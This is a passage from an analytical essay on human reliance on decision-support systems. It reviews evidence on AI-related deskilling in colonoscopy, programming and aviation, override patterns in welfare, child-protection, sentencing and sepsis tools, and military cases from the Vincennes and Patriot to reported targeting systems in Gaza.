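In a later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian and Polish studies disagree, although Yuichi Mori is an author of both.

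Pedersen and colleagues counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. The interval for the change between the periods before and after AI use, calculated with the same formula as before, runs from a fall of 4.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.7. A lasting loss of six points among these doctors is therefore unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

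But the experienced doctors did no better with AI, so they may have paid little attention to it and therefore not come to depend on it. The study also left out the smallest polyps, which the software helps most to find and which the Polish researchers did count.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No novices, one centre | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
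| Unaided work measured | On days without AI, within about three months | In rooms without AI, over three years | After the software was removed |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Steady or improved | No clear change |
| Main weakness | Patients and workload changed | Practice could hide a loss | Smallest polyps not counted |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If reliance on AI makes doctors search less hard, they may search properly again once they stop using it. This can't be the whole answer, because the Japanese doctors also used AI in some rooms while the researchers measured their work in others. An early dip that disappears within three years would fit all three studies, as would a Polish fall that had little to do with AI.

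Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. That study's researchers have become more cautious about it. In December 2025, replying to letters about the paper, they described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### What detection rates leave out

A doctor can raise her adenoma detection rate by finding more tiny polyps that would never have become dangerous. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection…*, Henry and East (2026) note that the Japanese doctors found more cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest the software's marks may distract doctors with trivial polyps.

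In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. This difference is harder to dismiss than the one in high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind. The letters give adenoma rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts were 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. The percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found, and AI increased that total by finding more small ones.

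Okumura replies that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to have missed them in rooms with or without AI. He thinks the patients in the rooms without AI probably had more cancer to begin with. If so, the matching left the two groups less similar than intended. This would weaken his finding on skill less, because that finding concerns changes over time within each group.

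In randomised trials, doctors usually find more adenomas with AI than without it. In the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues argue that these trials exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it makes doctors worse when they work without it.

American veterans' hospitals allow a test of this because some of them had no AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. Doctors at the comparison hospitals can't have grown dependent on software they didn't have, so at least some of the benefit seems to be real. The study did not measure how well doctors at the hospitals with the software could still work without it.

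### Airline pilots and the skills that fade first

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than endoscopists. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised.

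The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them. Without the moving map, they made more mistakes keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. They also struggled to recognise when an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

The pilots were better at handling the controls smoothly, the skill Bainbridge had expected to fade in plant operators. They had trouble with skills closer to those an operator of a decision-support system needs, such as noticing a faulty instrument. Someone who misses such a fault may steer in the wrong direction, even if they handle the controls well.

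However, Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they can't show that the pilots' navigation skills had declined, or that automation caused any decline. The evidence on manual control is also mixed. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened manual control.

### People who learn with a system

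Beginners have less skill to lose, but relying on a system may keep them from gaining it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), who did their research at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz to take without it.

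Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI users had finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a programmer needs to check an assistant's code.

Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored much better on the quiz than those who let it write everything. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions and would have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether those who let the assistant write everything would have caught up after a month of using the library every day at work.

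Reduced effort can appear within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026) reports randomised experiments in which people worked on problems such as mathematics with or without an AI assistant. After about ten minutes, the researchers took the assistant away. People who had used it then did worse and gave up more often than those who had worked alone from the start.

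Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to do arithmetic. The participants may have missed some useful practice, but their readiness to give up suggests that they had also become less willing to struggle with a hard problem. This makes it more plausible that reduced effort affected the results in the Polish clinics, although a doctor with a patient present has more reason to keep trying than someone who can quit an online task with almost no consequences.

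Some studies of medical trainees are more encouraging. In the Norwegian trial, the seven inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp in 31.9% of patients before they used AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. They seem to have kept more than half of the gain, but the three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the final phase, which raised the group's average. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost unchanged, at 1.03 times the odds at the start. This estimate doesn't account for the patients being older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease in the final phase. Both differences should have raised the detection rate, so the doctors may have lost a little skill.

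The trainees had therefore not clearly learned from the software or clearly lost skill. Because three of them did so few examinations at the end, the result for this group is less certain than the total suggests. By then, the trainees had also been in the study for about two years on average. They might be expected to improve in that time without AI, so a result of no change could conceal some failure to learn.

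Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without. They concluded that those trained with AI performed better colonoscopies. This is the right comparison for testing whether trainees acquire a skill, but with six people, one unusually talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

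*Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025) examines the same question in radiology. Eight residents (doctors in specialist training) scored the severity of lung damage on 150 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They worked without AI, with AI on request, and with AI always on display. With AI, the residents made smaller errors and agreed with one another more. They also resisted the system's larger mistakes.

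These results show that the residents performed better with help. "Upskilling" would mean that they also read X-rays better once the help was gone, but the study did not follow them to test this. Much of the research on trainees also does not test skill after the help is removed. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combines randomised trials of trainees who had AI assistance. According to Calafiore, an editorial on the veterans' hospitals warned that such software could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the software is removed.

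### No measurements of targeting skill

No published study appears to have measured whether officers or intelligence analysts become worse at assessing targets after using targeting software. The experiments with cadets, trainee officers and Israeli soldiers tested how people responded to information or advice. None measured the same people's unaided work before and after months of using a system. Armed forces may have run such studies in secret.

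An army could test in peacetime whether analysts lose skill after relying on software. It could give them old satellite photographs of sites whose use it has since confirmed, and ask them to pick out the military ones without software. It could repeat the test with new photographs after a year, and give both tests to a similar unit that had not received the software. Vallor's worry about moral deskilling would need a different test, because an analyst may recognise a barracks correctly and still judge badly whether to attack it.

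The colonoscopy results are a poor substitute for studies of analysts. When an endoscopist removes a polyp, a laboratory tells her what it was, so she keeps learning even if the software found it. An analyst often never learns who was in a building. Without that feedback, the analyst might lose skill faster than the endoscopist, or might have had less reliable skill to begin with.

### When losing a skill matters

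People have given up many skills without much harm. Few drivers can start an engine with a crank, and an accountant who has forgotten long division can use another calculator if the first one breaks. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to watch for every small polyp could pay more attention to bowel folds the camera has not yet shown, or to what to do about the polyps she finds.

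Such reallocation is possible, but the Polish study doesn't show that it happened, because the researchers did not measure an improvement in any other skill. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if doctors lose the abilities they need when the software is absent, faulty or misleading.

How much a loss matters when the system is absent depends on how often that happens. Suppose AI raises a clinic's detection rate by g points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers the rate by l points when it is off. If a share s of examinations take place without it, the clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall as long as

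(1 − s)g > sl, or s < g/(g + l)

The detection rate rose about 4.9 points at the veterans' hospitals relative to the comparison hospitals, and fell about 6 points among the Polish doctors. Based on these figures, AI would increase detection overall as long as fewer than 45% of examinations took place without it. A clinic whose software fails on three days a year would be far below that limit, although the figures come from different countries and one of them may not be an effect of AI.

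An army can't rely on such an average, because an enemy who jams a satellite link will do it on the day of an attack, when officers most need to be able to work without the system.

Loss of skill can also do harm while the system is running. A doctor who examines a colon with AI is supposed to find the polyps that the software misses, which takes the same skill she would use alone. Suppose 100 patients each have one polyp. The software marks 80 of the polyps, and the doctor would find 70% by herself. If the two miss polyps independently, together they miss 6. If her own rate drops to 55%, they miss 9, an increase the clinic would hardly notice.

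Now suppose the clinic buys a new camera whose images the software handles poorly, so it marks only 40 polyps. The doctor and the software would together have missed 18 polyps with her old skill, but they miss 27 with her reduced skill. Her decline now leads to 9 more missed polyps, three times as many as when the software worked well. In reality, the doctor and the software probably have trouble with the same faint polyps, so they would miss more than this in every case.

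Detecting some growths depends on the doctor even when the software works as usual. Sessile serrated lesions are polyps that can also turn into cancer, and AI did not help doctors in the veterans' hospitals find more of them. The Polish study's main measure excluded these lesions. The Polish researchers agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov, who wrote another of the letters, that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions because they take more effort to recognise, but nobody has tested this.

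An operator can sometimes check a system using a skill that the system does not replace. An accountant who has forgotten long division can still see that a bill for three coffees should not come to £900. A benefits caseworker can compare a payslip with a form even if she can no longer tell which claims look suspicious. An officer who has become worse at reading satellite photographs can still telephone someone who has seen the building, if something makes her doubt the system's label of "barracks".

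## Records of how civilian agencies and hospitals use recommendations

A benefits caseworker may know how to compare a payslip with a form but not do it when busy. Records from agencies and hospitals show what people did in real cases involving families, defendants or patients, often over several years. They rarely show which decision was right, partly because the advice sometimes changes the outcome. For example, a doctor may treat a patient because of a warning, and the illness never develops.

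### The same override rate can mean opposite things

Suppose four offices each decide 10,000 claims, and staff can either accept the system's recommendation or reverse it.

| Office | System's accuracy | What staff override | Overrides | Right decisions |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A | 99% | Only the wrong recommendations | 100 | 10,000 |
| B | 80% | 1% of recommendations, at random | 100 | 7,940 |
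| C | 70% | Only the wrong recommendations | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| D | 99% | 30% of recommendations, at random | 3,000 | 6,960 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A makes no mistakes and B gets a fifth of its claims wrong. Offices C and D also have the same rate, but D's staff have made an excellent system's results much worse. A manager can tell these offices apart only by checking whether the overridden recommendations were wrong and the accepted ones were right.

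### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Many studies have reported that clinicians often override warnings from prescribing software, according to Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. One suspected cause is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many unimportant warnings stop paying attention to important ones.

Some researchers have asked experts to use patients' records to judge the overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 warnings about drug interactions at American primary care practices between 2009 and 2011. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 warnings related to patients' kidneys. The last column below is based on the assumption that the reviewed overrides were typical.

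| Type of warning | Overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly dismissed per 100 warnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug interactions | 60% | 68% of 496 | about 19 |
| Kidneys | 78% | 29% of 289 | about 55 |

The estimated rate of inappropriate overrides is almost three times as high for the kidney warnings as for the interaction warnings, though the overall override rates differ by less than a third. The estimates are rough, partly because all the reviewed interaction overrides came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides in the interaction study, 34 put patients at greater risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

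In the kidney study, 40 prescribers received more than 20 warnings each and overrode 90.5% of them. Prescribers who received fewer warnings overrode 70% on average. Alert fatigue could explain the difference, but so could the patients they treated, since a doctor who treats many people with long-standing kidney disease may already have considered the risk described in the repeated warnings.

Doctors also comply with warnings that don't matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes a review of 382 warnings about frequently overridden drugs. Doctors had not overridden 182 of these warnings. The reviewers considered only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the 182 that doctors didn't override, the other 154 were irrelevant. A hospital that counted every accepted warning as a success would therefore greatly overestimate the software's benefit.

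### Profiles that Polish clerks left alone

Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software gave each piece of information a score from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. According to an article published by HIIG, a German institute for internet research, 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

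Clerks could change a profile but rarely did, even though the Polish algorithm was poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it relied on unreliable data and misapplied a psychological measurement model. Its developers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analysis. Many profiles were therefore probably wrong, but finding out how many would require a separate assessment of each person.

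The clerks had information that the software lacked. They had just talked to the person, while the software received only fixed answers, such as one of 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. But the HIIG article explains that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, add that the unemployed had no right of appeal. A clerk who left a wrong profile in place therefore had little reason to expect a formal challenge.

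Practice also varied from place to place. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the computer's decision was final in many areas, but elsewhere the profile was only part of a broader assessment, and some decisions could be adjusted to suit what the unemployed person expected. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) attributes the way clerks supervised the algorithm to public policy, office organisation, professional norms and the technology itself.

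If a clerk thinks a woman belongs in the second profile, he can try changing the answer about her main obstacle and letting the software recalculate. The log would then record no override. A very low override rate could therefore hide some active judgement as well as a lot of blind approval.

Even a clerk who knew the law well might not have known what the software was doing. Mazur found that the algorithm differed from Polish law far more than turning legal rules into code required, and that the differences reflected political decisions. Civil society groups and Poland's data protection authority had criticised the system before it was introduced, and the government eventually scrapped it.

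### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

For a time, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool displayed wrong scores because some database queries returned zeros for families that had a relevant history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. It would be unethical to gather this evidence by experiment, because an agency would have to deliberately show screeners wrong scores for real reports of child abuse.

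The study covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that includes the tool's introduction. Screeners clearly paid attention to the tool. After its introduction they still sent investigators in about 45% of cases, but they chose different ones. Among reports that the correct model would have placed in the highest-risk group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also caught many scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. If they had followed only the displayed score, these rates would have been the same.

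Staff had more trouble catching scores that were too high. They closed 34% of all the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 43% of those it marked in error. Even if half of all the marks were false, staff would have closed 25% of the correctly marked reports, so they would have been less than twice as likely to override a false mark as a correct one. If the only measure is how often decisions matched the corrected score, a difference this modest could easily mean that overrides did more harm than good.

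The corrected score is also an imperfect standard for judging screeners' decisions. It estimates a family's risk from official records, and a screener may have a good reason to close a high-scoring report, such as an investigation of the same family a few weeks earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the home visits. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. This check is fairly independent because the county's policy is to hide the score from investigators. It can't show what investigators would have found if they had visited the families whose reports screeners closed.

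Investigations also became more productive overall after the tool was introduced. The share that led to neither a new case nor a connection with an existing one fell from 63% to 56%. There was no comparison county, so something other than the tool may have contributed.

Screeners could have done all this without realising that the tool was faulty. They had the caller's account and could open the family's records, which still showed the history that the tool had read as zero. A screener who saw three earlier cases of neglect would worry about the child whatever the score was. Of the four kinds of understanding, she needed to know how she would judge the case without the system, and did not need to know why it had produced a score of 12.

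The tool didn't display the data behind its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if it had, screeners might have noticed the false zeros and discovered the fault. But screeners might also have trusted the displayed data and stopped opening the original records, and so missed more children at risk.

### Judges with aims of their own

In July 2002, courts throughout Virginia began using a risk score to decide which nonviolent offenders could safely avoid jail or prison. The score applied to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. Offenders received points for facts such as age, employment and earlier convictions. If the total was low enough, the judge saw a tick beside the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or, in more serious cases, a shorter jail sentence.

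Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges responded to an algorithm's recommendation that low-risk defendants be spared jail or prison. Defendants who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the recommendation itself almost certainly made the difference. Yet judges followed it for only 44% of low-risk defendants. Prosecutors also influenced these decisions, since most cases ended in guilty pleas.

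Judges may have departed from the official recommendation because they knew something about a defendant's risk that the score did not capture. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building a second risk score from a wider range of court data, but it did not predict when judges would depart. There was no sign that judges were correcting the tool's mistakes about risk, though they may still have learned something in court that no database contained.

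Age predicted the judges' decisions much better. Among defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 points more likely to spare those under 23. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 points relative to older ones. According to a simulation, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool.

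These overrides are hard to sort by whether the advice was right or wrong. A judge can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison would be unjust. Someone who measured only reoffending would count her decision as an error, even though it might be the main benefit of having a judge for those who care about mercy.

The tool did not clearly achieve its goals. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the overall rate of jail and prison sentences for eligible defendants did not change. The tool's limited accuracy may have contributed, along with the judges' leniency towards the young. Among people who served no time, the reoffending rate of the highest-scoring tenth was only about 14 percentage points above that of the lowest-scoring tenth.

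Counting later crimes is also a poor way to judge an individual override. Defendants who narrowly missed a recommendation for leniency were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, at least partly because people in prison have few chances to commit crimes outside. A judge who ignored every such recommendation would appear to prevent crime even if she could not tell which defendants were dangerous. To assess her overrides fairly, a court would also have to count the months that harmless people spent in prison.

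Judges seem to have used the tool less over time. They spared 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% in the years up to 2017. In a statewide survey, one judge compared using the tool to going to psychics, and 38% of judges said they relied mainly on their own experience.

In the later version of the paper, published under the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the tool would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young people. An override rate can't show whether the judges' overrides made things better, because that depends on how one weighs these two effects.

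### Sepsis patients the software never flagged

Override records omit cases in which the system should have given a warning but didn't. There can be many such cases with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, so hospitals have a strong reason to want early warnings.

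Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it issued alerts in 6,971 stays.

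Only 843 of the hospital stays with alerts, or about 12%, involved sepsis, and doctors had often started treatment without the model's help. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so a doctor would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one of them. Dismissing most of the alerts may have been sensible, but a doctor who assumed that patients without alerts did not have sepsis would have missed two-thirds of the cases.

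Epic had reported much better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher accepts that the company's analysis was not wrong but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes. A hospital could therefore have read an accurate test report and still misunderstood what the model would do for its patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the versions fairly, the hospitals had the new one send alerts while the old one calculated scores without sending alerts.

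The researchers used AUC to measure how well each model separated patients with sepsis from those without it. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers also set an alert threshold for each hospital system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Old version | New version |
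|---|---:|---:|
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but at this threshold it still misses four in ten cases of sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can reduce interruptions by silencing repeated alerts for the same patient, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

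The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

Live use also made the model harder to test. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. If an alert prompted doctors to do both for a patient who didn't need them, the study could count the false alarm as a correct alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived.

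The study did not measure whether fewer patients died or how often staff dismissed the alerts. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Knowledge, time and blame

Staff in all these settings had information that the software lacked, but they were not equally free to act on it. A Virginia judge could ignore a recommendation for leniency without explanation, because the ordinary sentence still complied with the guidelines. If she wanted to be lenient with a defendant whom the tool had not recommended, she generally had to give a written reason. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a report marked as a mandatory investigation. Staff still closed a third of these reports, so making overrides harder doesn't necessarily stop them.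 Requiring approval may even have made screeners more willing to override, because they no longer bore the responsibility alone.

People may also choose the error for which they are less likely to be blamed. If an Allegheny screener closes a report and the child dies, the mistake is terrible and public. An unnecessary investigation burdens a family, but it is much less likely to end a screener's career. Similarly, Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended.

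Virginia also introduced a risk score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, since they could blame the score if the offender committed another crime. If so, judges followed the score partly because it protected them, and we can't infer much from their decisions about whether they had checked it.

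Time matters most where alerts are frequent. If a nurse spends five minutes on each sepsis alert from the new Epic model, she will spend between 1¾ and nearly 3 hours for every case it catches 12 hours ahead. She might manage only a quick look at each patient. By contrast, Allegheny's screeners had time to open a family's records, and judges could consider a sentence well before they imposed it.

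The screeners who caught the wrong scores had also learned to read the county's records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who joined later, and have always had a score in front of them, would do as well. The data end 16 months after the tool's introduction, which is too soon to tell.

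## Investigations of military use, from air defence to AI-assisted targeting

Military operators often have less time than child-protection screeners and fewer records to check a recommendation against, and the public learns much less about their decisions. Published official inquiries provide the best evidence because investigators can question the crew and read the data the system recorded, although armed forces usually investigate themselves. Leaks from an unpublished inquiry are weaker evidence because outsiders cannot compare them with the full report. One operator's testimony can show what the work was like for that person, but not how common the experience was. Armies and manufacturers that deny a system was at fault know the system well but have reasons to defend it.

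### A climbing airliner reported as a descending fighter

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew, who identified each one and advised the captain. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, and the Pentagon published a censored version of his report that August.

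Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. But the ship's data tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

The confusion began when an operator who was trying to identify the aircraft briefly picked up a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty thought the military signal probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the flight had just left, because the operator was still listening to the area around the airport as the airliner flew away. From then on, Fogarty believed, the crew unconsciously distorted what they read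 to fit the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment".

They had little time to notice the mistake. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first considered the aircraft a possible threat. He also knew that in May 1987 the crew of another American ship, USS Stark, had held their fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and its missiles had killed 37 sailors.

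The correct altitude was available on the Vincennes, but the display made it awkward to use. The large screens in front of the captain showed where an aircraft was but not how high. Altitude appeared as a number on smaller consoles, so someone had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The official review recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

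Later accounts offer another explanation, that track numbers were mixed up. Kristen Dotterway (1992) examined this possibility in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The ships' shared network then changed it to 4131 and reused 4474 for an American military aircraft, which was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read out a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. Fogarty's explanation suggests that crews need better preparation for stress, while the mix-up would be a fault in the network's design. Aegis did not show the airliner descending in either account.

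The crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct data, although people sometimes cite the case as a warning against trusting computers. It is not clear evidence of algorithm aversion either, because nobody is known to have rejected the altitude because it came from a machine. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless, so a person could reach the right answer at the time, but unlike the Vincennes crew he was not fighting gunboats.

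### Patriot crews and a wrong label

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence batteries accepted wrong labels from the system's software. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the software's rules for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. It thought narrower rules, based on the missiles Iraq might have, would have been better. The Tornado's flight path fitted the rules, and the battery received no friendly reply to its identification signal, probably because the aircraft's transponder had failed.

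The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could see little of the wider air traffic. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if the crew had waited. They could therefore have caught this error without understanding the software's classification rules, but waiting may be fatal when the missile is real.

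On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. That arrangement would suit a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

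With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very accurate classifier will make some dangerous mistakes. Suppose the software mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and recognises all nine real missiles. It will label about 13 objects as missiles, four of them friendly aircraft. An operator told only that the software classifies 99.99% of aircraft correctly would not know that almost a third of its missile warnings are false.

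The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot crews for the US Army, was less confident that having a person in the control van would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that supervising such a system takes expertise that routine drills do not provide. Bainbridge had made much the same argument about industrial plants.

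The Vincennes crew would have done better to rely more on their system, and a general order to trust the computer might have saved the airliner. The Patriot crews had in effect already received such an order, and they would have done better to rely on their system less.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers in Gaza have described approving dozens of recommendations a day, whereas the crews in 1988 and 2003 had to judge one aircraft at a time. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported most of these accounts. His article *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) describes the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. *'Lavender'* (2024) describes a system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants.

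Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved widespread use of the list. If the sample was representative, as many as 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

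According to these officers, an operator often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could reveal that the software had picked a woman by mistake. But if a militant had given his phone to his brother, the operator would hear a man's voice and approve the wrong target.

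One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take almost 6,200 hours, or a little over three weeks for 50 officers. Ten minutes might still not be enough to establish whether someone is a fighter, but an army that can mobilise thousands of people can find 50 officers to do the checks. If the checks took only 20 seconds, commanders had probably decided that 20 seconds was enough.

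The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the legal definition. This account conflicts with the officers' testimony about how they used the system, but less clearly about what the system was, since software that cross-references sources can also produce a ranking. Israel has published no inquiry that would settle the matter. *The Guardian* also reported the officers' testimony, but it got the testimony from Abraham, so its report was not independent confirmation.

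Later reporting placed more of the responsibility on commanders. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (*The New York Times*, 2024) described an order issued on 7 October 2023 allowing mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Abraham's sources had described similar limits for attacks on junior militants.

Automation bias is therefore only one possible explanation for the quick approvals. An officer may doubt a name and still approve it because his commanders have already accepted that one in ten will be wrong. This would also fit the experiment in which Israeli military personnel were reluctant to approve strikes recommended by an AI system, because they had no commander waiting for the next target.

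### Maven in the war with Iran

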